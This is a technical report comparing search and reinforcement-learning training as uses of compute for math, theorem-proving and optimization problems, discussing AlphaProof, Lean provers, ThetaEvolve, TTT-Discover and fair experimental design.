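The interaction is −85 points. This is more than the ceiling effect in the previous table, because the trained model with search does far worse than the original model with search. The original model overtakes the trained one at seven attempts, so an experiment that stopped at four attempts would show only a benefit from training.

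The average success rate alone doesn't show the loss. If training had raised the success rate on each problem to 45%, the one-attempt average would have been the same, but 64 attempts would have solved both almost every time.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, reports a real pair of problems much like A and B. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved two problems from the 2024 AIME in 14 of 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. Luck in sampling can't explain the difference, because when Yang split the trained model's attempts into two halves, the model solved the first problem 53 and 52 times out of 64 and never solved the second in either half.

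The standard theory of RLVR predicts a very different result. Training with a penalty for drifting from the original model has a known ideal solution, which multiplies the probability of every correct attempt, relative to every wrong one, by the same factor. The odds of success on every problem then rise by that factor. Raising A from 10% to 90% multiplies its odds by 81, and the same factor would also raise B to 90%.

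Yang derives a more general formula that lets two equally hard problems separate. It allows training to raise the probability of each attempt to some power before rescaling, which favors attempts that were already common. Take squaring as an example, and leave out the reward. Suppose the model has one way of solving each problem, with a probability of 10%. On A, its errors are spread over 90 different attempts with a probability of 1% each. On B, it makes the same error 90% of the time. After squaring and rescaling, the success rate on A is

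$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 90 \times 0.01^2} \approx 53\%, \qquad \text{and on B it is} \qquad \frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1\%.$$

A reward for correct attempts would raise both figures but leave a large gap between them. Training can therefore have very different effects on two problems with the same success rate, depending on whether the model tends to repeat one particular wrong answer.

Developers can also train a model specifically for search. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, note that raising a problem's success rate from 50% to 90% adds almost nothing to pass@100, although ordinary training keeps working on it. In fine-tuning for $N$ attempts, they multiply the usual update for each problem by

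$$\frac{Np(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}.$$

For $N = 64$, this weight is about 0.72 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.008 for one it solves 10% of the time, so training concentrates on the harder problem.

On the MATH benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with these weights scored 67.6% at pass@64, compared with 59.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its pass@1 was lower, at 13.5% compared with 15.8%. The standard errors are about 2 points for each pass@64 figure and 1.6 for each pass@1 figure, so the evidence is stronger for the gain than for the loss. A negative interaction in another experiment may therefore be specific to its training objective, and a different objective might work better with search.

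### What does a fair test need?

The four-way comparison measures an interaction, but it can't show how best to use a fixed amount of compute, because the condition with both search and training uses the most. That also requires testing the original model with the same total compute, all used for search. If training takes as much compute as $C$ attempts and the trained model then makes 16 attempts at each of $Q$ new problems, the original model should get $16 + C/Q$ attempts per problem. In the ideal case above, the trained model's 16 attempts do as well as 256 by the original model, so training is the better use of compute if $C/Q$ is less than 240.

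Comparing training and search at equal multiples is not the same as comparing them at equal compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning. Even if Ord's estimate is right, training can still save more compute than it uses if the model is applied to enough problems.

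The measure of compute can also change which method appears to use less of it. *StarOR* (2026) combines tree search with reinforcement learning at test time to translate written problems into mathematical optimization models. It scored 2.8 points higher than majority vote over repeated attempts and used 117,000 tokens, compared with 265,000 for voting. But it took 209 seconds, compared with 120 for voting, partly because it had to update the weights. *StarOR* therefore doesn't claim that the two methods used equal compute.

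Each condition should also use a model suited to its number of attempts. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared small language models with equal budgets for initial training and for inference in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They tested the models on LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage. The usual way of dividing training compute between model size and data gave a model with 455 million parameters, and the inference budget allowed it about two attempts. The same budget allowed about 27 attempts for a model with 37 million parameters trained on far more text. The larger model scored 27.3% and the smaller one 49.9%, so choosing a model for its performance on single attempts would have understated how well search can perform.

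All four conditions should use the same problems, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. The set of problems must also be large enough, because an interaction combines the errors of four measurements. With 30 problems, one attempt at each, and success rates near 50%, each condition has a standard error of about 9 points. If the four errors were independent, the interaction would have a standard error of 18 points. Walter and Belo note that medical trials of this kind are often too small to detect interactions. For a fixed number of attempts, more problems usually help more than more attempts at each. In simulations based on one pair of models, Yang found that about a million attempts gave an 88% chance of detecting a loss from training when spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% when spread over 1,000.

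A test of general improvement must exclude problems used in training, since the model could have memorized their answers. Test-time training, such as Yuksekgonul and colleagues' work on a GPU kernel, deliberately trains on the target problem. Its training compute counts toward the compute used to solve that one problem, so the fair comparison is with a longer search for the same answer.

The test needs enough attempts to reveal lost coverage and problems hard enough to leave room for a joint gain. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) compares search with test-time training on writing programs that must be both correct and faster than a reference. A single attempt succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% for best-of-16. Test-time training did badly by itself, reaching only 30.6%, but no training method could have added more than 0.1 points to best-of-16.

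Finally, the original and trained models need the same verifier and enough tokens to finish their answers. If only one of them can use unit tests to choose among its attempts, the comparison partly measures the value of the tests. A token limit can also distort the comparison, because unfinished attempts count as wrong. Yang found that one original model reached an 8,000-token limit before finishing in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. On the same 1,000 problems, the trained model stayed ahead through 64 attempts at this limit, but the original model overtook it when the limit was 32,000 tokens.

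## What does theorem proving show when search and training are both scaled?

Theorem proving is a good domain for scaling both search and training because Lean checks every proof exactly. In the published results, training makes each search more productive, and search still helps after training. It is much less clear whether training on variants of one hard problem works better than searching longer for its proof.

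AlphaProof is the most fully documented case, although later systems have overtaken its scores. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a general-purpose model in a simple loop solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems written in Lean. *Numina Fuse* (2026) cites a September 2026 leaderboard on which several systems have a reported score of 672. AlphaProof remains useful here because its developers varied the amount of both training and search.

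### How AlphaProof learns from its own searches

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. DeepMind first trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs. Each step pairs the state of a proof with the tactic a person used next. This training taught the network to write valid Lean and gave it a first estimate of how many steps a proof still needed.

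Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had written in Lean. A prover needs a separate statement for each proof, whereas a Go program can reach every position by starting from an empty board. Hubert and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each problem. The work took about 100,000 TPU-days (days of computing on one of Google's AI chips).

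Many translations were wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator's success rate was 60%. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check the result. Bad translations therefore change which statements AlphaProof trains on without rewarding invalid proofs.

For each attempt, AlphaProof's scheduler picks a statement and randomly asks for a proof or a disproof. The tree search then runs a limited number of simulations, each expanding the tree from one unexplored state. In the settings Hubert and colleagues published, the limit starts at 250 and grows by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000. Statements that AlphaProof has proved 12 times in a row get a thousandth of the usual sampling weight, and those it keeps failing to settle get a tenth.

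When an AlphaProof search succeeds, the steps of the proof or disproof become training data. The network learns to predict the tactic used in each state and the number of steps left. If a proof splits into branches of three and seven steps, the target for steps left is seven rather than ten, which encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty. Failed searches add nothing to the training data. The training is therefore expert iteration on verified successes, though one example in ten still comes from Mathlib.

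An exact verifier also makes it safe to edit a proof before training on it. Kripner and Straka (2026) built *NanoProof*, a small open prover that follows AlphaProof's search. Their program removes one tactic at a time and uses Lean to check whether the rest of the proof still works. In one training run, it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. Gwern proposed cutting dead ends from written reasoning, but those edits can't be checked in the same way.

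### What training did to the search

AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Hubert and colleagues saved versions of the agent along the way and measured how many simulations each needed to reach a given solve rate on past IMO problems. The final version solved about 30% with only 300 simulations. Earlier versions never reached that rate, even with far more search.

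Training therefore did more than somewhat reduce the search needed to find the same proofs. With a fixed network, search can explore only the tactics the network proposes, and AlphaProof samples six at a time. If the network almost never proposes a necessary step, thousands of simulations may miss it. Training on millions of other statements can make the network propose that step often. The experiment can't show whether earlier versions would have found the proofs eventually, because every search had a limit.

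Search also remained useful after training. Raising the final agent's search budget from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem, a 360-fold increase, added 10.5 percentage points on a set of past IMO problems and 11.5 on a set of Putnam problems.

These results don't establish that training took less compute than search would have on those problems. The IMO set has 258 problems, so the main training run used about 310 TPU-days per problem, or 620 times as much as the longest search. Including the translation work raises the figure to about 700 TPU-days. Hubert and colleagues didn't give an early version of the agent that much search. However, the compute used for training can be spread over any number of later problems.

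### Training on variants of the target problem

When a long search doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof can repeat its training loop with a focus on that problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini first writes variants of the problem in Lean, including special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. If the problem concerns all whole numbers, for example, a variant might cover only the even ones. Another program systematically changes the problem's assumptions and conclusion. Promising variants then become starting points for further variants, for up to 15 rounds.

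This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target. Lean checks that they are well formed, but many may be false. A copy of the trained agent tries to prove or disprove them, starting with 125 simulations and doubling the budget after each failure. The network trains on the results that Lean accepts, and the improved network guides the next searches. The agent also keeps trying the target itself, and work on the target and its variants stops once the agent proves the target.

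Like the prefixes in PrefixRL, the variants give the model some successes to learn from when every attempt at the target fails. They don't require a solution to the target, but some of them must be easy enough to solve and similar enough to the target to be useful for training.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof used this method to prove three of the five problems outside geometry, spending two to three days on each. One of the three was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Experts had translated all five statements into Lean by hand.

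Hubert and colleagues also tested the method on two larger sets: formal-imo, which contains the 258 non-geometry problems from past IMOs, and PutnamBench-test, which contains 189 Putnam problems from even-numbered years.

| Method | Compute per problem | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
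| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

### Would a longer search have done as well?

Hubert and colleagues emphasize that test-time training added about 15 points to the results of the 12-hour search. But the training budgets were 50 and 500 TPU-days per problem, which are 100 and 1,000 times the search budget, and they don't report a search that used as much compute as either.

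The two search results allow a rough estimate of what such a search might have achieved. Between 2 TPU-minutes and 12 TPU-hours, each tenfold increase in compute added about 4.1 points on formal-imo and 4.5 on PutnamBench-test. If that trend continued, a search with budget $B$, measured in TPU-days, would solve

$$43.7 + 4.1 \log_{10}\frac{B}{0.5} \quad \text{and} \quad 39.4 + 4.5 \log_{10}\frac{B}{0.5}$$

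percent of the two sets. The estimates come out close to the measured results of test-time training:

| Problems and budget | Search, extrapolated | Test-time training, measured |
|---|---|---|
| formal-imo, 50 TPU-days | 52% | 53.9% |
| formal-imo, 500 TPU-days | 56% | 58.3% |
| PutnamBench-test, 50 TPU-days | 48% | 45.5% |
| PutnamBench-test, 500 TPU-days | 53% | 56.1% |

The differences are about 3 points or less, which is five or six problems in each set. Extrapolating the odds of success instead of the percentages changes the estimates by less than 2 points. We therefore can't determine from the overall scores how much AlphaProof gained from updating its weights, as opposed to using more compute.

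A line through two points is weak evidence about a budget 1,000 times larger. Search gains often flatten, as Jones found in Hex, and in that case test-time training would have a real advantage. The results by subject, which Hubert and colleagues give in their supplement, show how much depends on the shape of the curve. The same extrapolation for formal-imo at 50 TPU-days gives:

| Subject | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Search, extrapolated | Test-time training, measured |
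|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 53.1% | 60% | 67.9% |
| Combinatorics | 13.5% | 15% | 17.6% |
| Number theory | 61.3% | 79% | 70.3% |

Test-time training scored 8 points above the search trend in algebra and 9 points below it in number theory. The number theory trend was unlikely to last, because search had improved so quickly that the same line would pass 88% at 500 TPU-days. The algebra result is the better sign that test-time training adds something beyond longer search, but the difference is about nine problems, and algebra is the most favorable of three subjects.

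Even if test-time training clearly beat longer search, that wouldn't show that the weight updates were responsible. Gemini generates the variants, so some of the gain could come from how it simplifies or divides the problem. A proved variant might also help directly as a lemma, without training. A better experiment would give the same compute to three methods: searching for the target alone, searching with fixed weights while using proved variants as lemmas, and full test-time training.

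Hubert and colleagues trained on the variants of many targets in the same run, so the budget of 50 TPU-days is an average across targets, and practice on one target may have helped with another. Someone with a single theorem to prove might therefore get less from 50 TPU-days.

### Search before and after training

An older experiment provides the four-way comparison that AlphaProof's published scores lack. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, used expert iteration to train a 774-million-parameter model that writes Lean tactics. They tested it before and after on miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems. Each attempt was itself a tree search that expanded up to 512 states. On the 244 validation problems, the solve rates were:

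| Model | 1 search | 8 searches | 64 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 28.5% | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| After expert iteration | 33.6% | 41.2% | 47.3% |

Training added 5.1 points with one search and 6.1 with 64, a difference of 1.0 point, or about two problems. On the separate test problems, training added 0.7 points less with 64 searches than with one. Both differences are within the uncertainty of sets this small, so the gains from search and training were nearly additive.

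The same improvement looks larger when measured in searches. After training, eight searches solved as many validation problems as 64 had before, a factor of about eight. A single search after training matched about 4.6 searches before it, an estimate interpolated from the original model's results. Extra attempts showed no sign of canceling the benefit of training, at least up to 64.

However, the training took about 2,000 days on an Nvidia A100 chip, while one proof search took about 0.1 A100-hours. The same compute could have run about 480,000 searches, or nearly 2,000 for each validation problem. This comparison matters if the goal is to solve only those problems.

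Polu and colleagues also compared expert iteration with search at equal compute, using theorems from Mathlib. They searched repeatedly with the original model, then estimated how many theorems it would have solved if all the training compute had gone into more searches. Expert iteration solved more theorems, and its advantage grew with compute. They extrapolated the search result at the highest budget, as in the AlphaProof calculation, but by fitting a series of measurements rather than two points.

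Their experiment on artificial inequalities shows how training can help with problems that search alone doesn't solve. They generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty, without proofs. The model first learned from inequalities it could prove, then used what it had learned to attempt harder ones. It eventually proved six of the 800 at the highest level, while repeated search with the original model proved none. Six is a small number, but it supports the idea behind AlphaProof's variants, that practice on easier problems can make a harder one solvable.

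### Larger provers and longer searches

Recent systems continue the pattern, though most changed several things at once. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a ByteDance model that proves lemmas one at a time and can call Lean, Python and a search engine for Mathlib. During reinforcement learning, its accuracy on 200 Putnam problems rose both with a search budget of eight attempts and with a larger budget that also let each attempt restart up to eight times with a summary of what had gone wrong.

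Part of the training taught the model to find proofs without such restarts. The developers kept statements that it could prove only after seeing a summary of earlier failures, then asked it to prove them without the summary. When this training succeeds, the model can find in a single attempt a proof that used to take several linked attempts. Attempts on the training problems also became shorter, falling from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000, so the same number of tokens covered about 1.6 times as many attempts.

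The trained prover alone solved 359 of 660 Putnam problems with the larger of the two budgets. A full search workflow raised this to 580. In this workflow, one model writes a proof in ordinary language, another divides it into lemmas, and the prover works on each lemma. If the prover can't prove a lemma, the system divides it again. The number of solved problems rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, and some solutions appeared only after two days.

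The previous version, described in *Seed-Prover* (2025), allows an informal comparison. It solved 201 of 657 problems with its lightest search and about half with a heavier search. Search thus added about 20 percentage points to the older system and 33 to the newer one. Training can't be credited with the whole difference, because the newer workflow also uses additional models and divides problems differently.

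*Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search...* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how to keep training useful over many rounds. Its prover, BFS-Prover-V2, ran about 10 million tree searches per round on 3 million statements. It was trained on tactics from successful proofs, except those to which the model gave a very high or very low probability. The model had little left to learn from the likely tactics, and the unlikely ones were often needlessly complicated. This filter could also discard the unusual but valuable steps that a long search might find.

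When progress stopped, the developers used the latest prover to solve all the old problems again, and it often found shorter proofs. They discarded the old training data and trained a fresh model from an earlier checkpoint on the new proofs. Performance fell at first but later passed its previous peak. Xin and colleagues attribute the recovery to greater variety in the fresh model's tactics, which gave later searches more to explore.

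The 7-billion-parameter version solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 73.0% for its predecessor of the same size. A 32-billion-parameter version solved 86.1%, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan intermediate goals raised that to 95.1%. These scores combine results from many searches. Xin and colleagues don't test the planner with an untrained prover, so the improvement from better search could be larger or smaller without the training.

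Search and training can be combined in a similar way for natural-language proofs, but without Lean's exact check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to score proofs and used its scores to train another to write them. At test time, the final model started with 64 proofs per problem, generated 64 critiques of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Shao and colleagues didn't run the same search with the model from before this training, so we can't tell how much training and search each contributed to the score.

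By October 2026, the strongest results no longer depended on a prover built specially for Lean. Moalla and colleagues gave general-purpose models a simple set of Lean tools and let them work until they found a proof or the budget ran out. Whenever a proof failed, the model summarized its progress and continued. One successful attempt included 1,123 of these summaries. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, extending one attempt could cost less than starting several independent ones. Pass@k, which measures success over k independent attempts, can therefore underestimate what search can achieve when later work builds on earlier work.

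This loop also allows a comparison between models, because the search procedure stays the same. On 100 research problems with known solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 with a limit of $25 per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same number with a limit below $9, and eventually solved 78. On a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38 per problem, while Gemini solved 81 at $113. The stronger model needed less search to reach the same score, and solved more problems with more search. But the two models differ in size, data and price as well as training, so the savings don't measure the effect of training on earlier proofs.

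A much cheaper general model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched AlphaProof's 50 solutions on the same research problems for less than an estimated $0.30 per problem. Kripner and Straka say it is still an open question whether a small specialized prover could compete with such models at equal compute. They released NanoProof's data, code and weights partly so that others could test this. They trained NanoProof in 45 hours with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute, and it solved 51.3% of the miniF2F validation problems with 256 search iterations. Because the run was so small, university researchers could repeat the training and search with each version at the same set of budgets.

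## What happens when a model is trained on the very problem it is searching?

AlphaProof trains on variants of a theorem because failed proofs of the theorem itself give it nothing to learn from. Many optimization problems don't have this difficulty. A layout of circles or a piece of code for a graphics chip gets a numerical score, and even a small improvement raises the score. A model can therefore train on its own attempts at the target problem long before any of them sets a record.

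A continuous score also lets each attempt start from an earlier solution. The score shows when an edit has helped, so the search can keep that edit and build on it, and no single attempt has to make every improvement itself.

### What search achieves with fixed weights

AlphaEvolve works this way without any training. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a person first writes an evaluator, a starting program and a description of the problem, often with advice on how to improve known results. A language model then repeatedly modifies the better programs by specifying which passages to replace and the new text for each. When the database of scored programs is full, AlphaEvolve removes those that rank poorly on measures such as score and diversity. Each prompt contains only a few programs, so prompts stay short even in a long search.

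Such a search can be cheap. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to fill grids with zeros and ones. The goal is to fit in as many ones as possible without having any three rows and three columns whose nine crossings all contain ones. For three grid sizes, the search reached the known upper limit, which settled the exact answer. An 11-by-21 grid, for example, can hold at most 116 ones. The search also produced lower bounds for 41 other open cases, though it matched only four of the seven known answers they tried to reproduce. Each grid size cost about $15 to $30. Training on the target problem has to improve on this kind of search by enough to justify its extra cost.

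### Training the model that writes the edits

ThetaEvolve, which Wang and colleagues released in November 2025, adds training to the search loop. It uses one small open model instead of several large ones, and its database holds 10,000 programs, compared with 70 in OpenEvolve's usual settings. In their tests, searches with a small database improved faster at first, but only those with a large database kept improving, probably because it preserved more variety.

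At each step, ThetaEvolve picks 32 programs from the database and asks the model for 16 edited versions of each. The evaluator scores all 512 results, and GRPO compares the 16 versions that came from the same parent. The updated model then writes the next 512. Attempts that don't produce a valid solution get a negative score:

| Result of the attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| No edit in the required format | −0.4 |
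| No change to the program | −0.3 |
| A program that crashes, times out or gives no solution | −0.2 |
| An invalid solution, such as overlapping circles | −0.1 |

ThetaEvolve also penalizes any program that matches one already in the database once comments are removed. Near a record, most edits lower the score, so without this penalty, training could teach the model to return the parent program unchanged as a safe way to earn a high reward.

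For some problems, Wang and colleagues also stretch the range of scores. On one problem, good solutions score between 0.90 and 0.96, so two valid solutions differ far less in score than a valid and an invalid one. Without this stretching, GRPO would teach the model to avoid errors but hardly to distinguish a good solution from a better one.

They compared training with search alone on two models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The Hadamard problem asks for a 29-by-29 matrix of +1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant. Each autocorrelation problem asks for a function that proves a tighter bound on a mathematical constant. The table gives the mean of three runs:

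| Problem | Model | With training | Search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 1.5B | 2.350 in 200 steps | 2.099 in 600 steps |
| Third autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.5B | 1.641 in 200 steps | 1.677 in 600 steps |
| Hadamard (higher is better) | 1.5B | 0.4808 in 100 steps | 0.4920 in 300 steps |
| Circle packing | 8B | 2.635984 in 65 steps | 2.635954 in 100 steps |
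| Third autocorrelation | 8B | 1.521 in 65 steps | 1.549 in 100 steps |
| Hadamard | 8B | 0.570 in 65 steps | 0.552 in 100 steps |
| Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | 8B | 0.9444 in 65 steps | 0.9418 in 100 steps |

Training had the better mean in every comparison but one of the seven, the Hadamard problem with the smaller model. There, training's mean was 0.4808 and search's was 0.3264 after 100 steps each, but search alone overtook training with another 200 steps. The best trained run still beat the best search run, 0.5635 to 0.5375. The means imply that the other two trained runs averaged 0.439, compared with 0.469 for the other two search runs. Wang and colleagues write that training consistently won, which is true of the best run on every problem but not of this mean.

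Even with its extra steps, search alone probably used less compute than search with training. Setlur and colleagues estimate that generating an attempt and training on it takes four times as much compute as only generating it. Search alone got three times as many steps with the smaller model and about one and a half times as many with the larger. More steps might not have helped the larger model much, though. Between steps 65 and 100, its mean score on the Hadamard problem rose only from 0.5500 to 0.5515, and its best score didn't change.

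Training also had settings to tune that search alone did not. On the third autocorrelation problem, the smaller model's best trained run did worse than search alone with one way of stretching the scores and better with another. Wang and colleagues recommend first running the search without training and choosing these settings from the scores it reaches, which means a developer has to run both.

The larger model beat AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result of 2.63586 both with and without training. Its best run with training beat its best search run without training by only about two millionths, so training contributed little to the new record.

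Reusing earlier solutions mattered more than training. When Wang and colleagues trained the model but always started it from the initial program, it did much worse than ThetaEvolve with training, and also worse than ThetaEvolve without training. A model that always starts from the same weak program can learn to make the first few improvements, but it gets no practice improving programs that are already strong.

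### Training for the best attempt

GRPO raises the average reward, but a search for a record needs only one excellent solution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built TTT-Discover, which they released in January 2026, around this difference. For a starting solution $s$, it trains the model to maximize an *entropic objective*,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\right],$$

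where $a$ is an attempt and $R$ is its reward. Dividing by $\beta$ puts the objective on the same scale as the reward without changing which policy is best for a given $\beta$. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the result is the average reward. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the highest reward the policy can reach.

Take the two circle-packing policies from the beginning of this report, one that always reaches 2.60 and one that reaches 2.636 once in 100 attempts and otherwise produces an invalid layout with a reward of 0. The first scores 2.60 for every $\beta$. For large $\beta$, the second scores about

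$$2.636 - \frac{\ln 100}{\beta}.$$

The objective therefore prefers the unreliable policy once $\beta$ is above about 128.

The gradient multiplies each attempt's update by $e^{\beta R}$ divided by the average of $e^{\beta R}$, minus one. Suppose that four of eight attempts at a GPU program fail, three run in 2,000 microseconds, and one runs in 1,900. Let the reward be 2,000 divided by the runtime, or 0 for a failure. With $\beta = 40$, the two methods give these advantages:

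| Attempt | GRPO | Entropic objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 microseconds | +1.08 | +4.86 |
| 2,000 microseconds | +0.97 | −0.29 |
| Failure | −1.00 | −1.00 |

GRPO mainly trains the model to write programs that work. The entropic objective slightly lowers the probability of the ordinary working program and strongly reinforces the faster one.

A large fixed $\beta$ makes early training unstable, while a small one gives almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore sets $\beta$ separately for each starting solution, limiting how far the weighting of attempts can move from equal. It also penalizes drift from the original model.

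To choose which solution to extend, TTT-Discover gives each stored solution $s$ the score

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}.$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward of any solution that the model has produced directly from $s$, or the reward of $s$ itself if the model hasn't tried yet. $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the database. $T$ counts all extensions so far, $n(s)$ counts those of $s$ and its descendants, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. Similar rules in game-playing programs use the average result for $Q$. With the maximum, one very fast descendant makes a program worth returning to, even if all the others failed.

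Each run trains the open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps with 512 attempts per step, which costs about $500. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the result with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the original model:

| Problem | Earlier best | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
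| Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul GPU program, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder geometry contest (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest (higher) | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |

TTT-Discover beat independent sampling on all six problems and set a record on five. On the second autocorrelation problem, AlphaEvolve's bound remained better. In another GPU competition, TTT-Discover didn't significantly beat the best human program, and in circle packing it only matched the known records.

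Independent sampling is a weak baseline on problems where solutions improve step by step, because it never builds on a good solution. The comparison matches the number of attempts but doesn't count the compute used to update the weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve with 25,600 attempts, and it did worse than TTT-Discover on the three mathematics problems in the table. But OpenEvolve's long prompts left many attempts without enough room to finish, so this comparison is also unfair to search. Separating the effects of training and reusing solutions requires turning off each one in turn.

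### Do training and reuse add up?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this for the TriMul program, which speeds up a calculation used in predicting protein structures. Every condition used the same number of attempts. The figures are the runtimes, in microseconds, of the best program from each run:

| | Start from scratch | Reuse solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training with the entropic objective | 5,274 | 1,203 |
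| Training for average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |

The first two rows form a four-way comparison. Training alone saved 78 microseconds, reuse alone saved 3,292, and both together saved 4,149. The interaction, meaning the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains, is

$$4{,}149 - (78 + 3{,}292) = +779 \text{ microseconds}.$$

The joint gain from training and reuse is also larger than the sum of their separate gains when measured in the logarithm of the runtime. Training alone made the program 1.015 times as fast, and reuse alone made it 2.60 times as fast. If these factors multiplied, the two together would make it 2.64 times as fast, but the measured figure is 4.45. Training cut the runtime by 1.5% when every attempt started from scratch and by 42% when attempts built on earlier solutions.

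The third row shows that the extra gain depends on how the model trains. When the model trains for average reward, the same calculation gives an interaction of only 51 microseconds, and the joint speedup of 2.70 is close to the 2.61 expected from multiplying the separate speedups. Reuse therefore gives the model better programs to train on, but in this experiment the model benefited much from them only when training favored the best attempts. A fixed $\beta$ gave an intermediate result of 1,484 microseconds.

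These results come from one task, and the best program in a run depends partly on luck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention an early lucky program in a run that used a simpler rule for choosing solutions and reached 1,329 microseconds. The comparison matches the number of attempts rather than compute, so search with reuse could have run longer on the compute that training used. But its scores had stopped improving, so a longer run might not have closed the gap.

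A second four-way comparison came out differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, kept the weights fixed and had the model write down what it learned. Their method, TTME, regularly prompts the model to review recent attempts and update two sets of notes. One set contains practical advice, such as how to avoid a common error, and the other contains ideas that have raised scores and when they apply. Before each new round, the model picks ideas that might improve the chosen programs and adapts them into instructions.

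Liu and colleagues tested the notes within TTT-Discover's own search, with a model of 8 billion parameters. All four conditions reuse earlier solutions:

| | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.944771 | 0.380957 |
| Training | 0.9472 | 0.380932 |
| Notes | 0.949248 | 0.380927 |
| Both | 0.944141 | 0.380944 |

Training and notes each helped on both problems, but together they did worse than either alone. On the autocorrelation problem, combining them did slightly worse than using neither. When the two were combined, the trained model also wrote the notes, and training it to produce better programs may have made it worse at writing them. Notes and training could also overlap, since both carry lessons from earlier attempts into later ones, whereas reuse adds something that training lacks.

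With the larger gpt-oss-120b, using the notes also gave better results than those published for training on all three problems tested, reaching 0.380862 on Erdős's problem, but it did not beat AlphaEvolve's record on the second autocorrelation problem. With the smaller model, using notes took 83% to 85% less computation than training and about half the running time. These results give good reason to doubt that training is the best way to use compute on a single problem.

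However, the differences in score are small enough for luck to matter. Liu and colleagues copied the training scores from the original papers. On the second autocorrelation problem, they got 0.9474 from a single run of ThetaEvolve's search without training, while the best of Wang and colleagues' three such runs, with the same number of attempts, reached 0.9433. That difference is more than three times the advantage that notes had over training on this problem in ThetaEvolve's framework. The saving in compute is therefore much better established than the improvement in scores.

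### Training only the model that chooses what to try

A good idea can score badly because the model makes a mistake in the code. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve++*, found this especially troublesome when small models had to modify complex software. Their system, released in May 2026, therefore has a small *adviser* model propose ideas, judge whether they are new, and pick one to test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the code. Training changes only the adviser's weights.

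Yan and colleagues' problems also take much longer to score. In one, each proposal changes a video recommendation system, and the evaluator has to train the system before measuring its accuracy, which may take up to 20 minutes. They therefore use eight attempts per update, compared with 512 in TTT-Discover.

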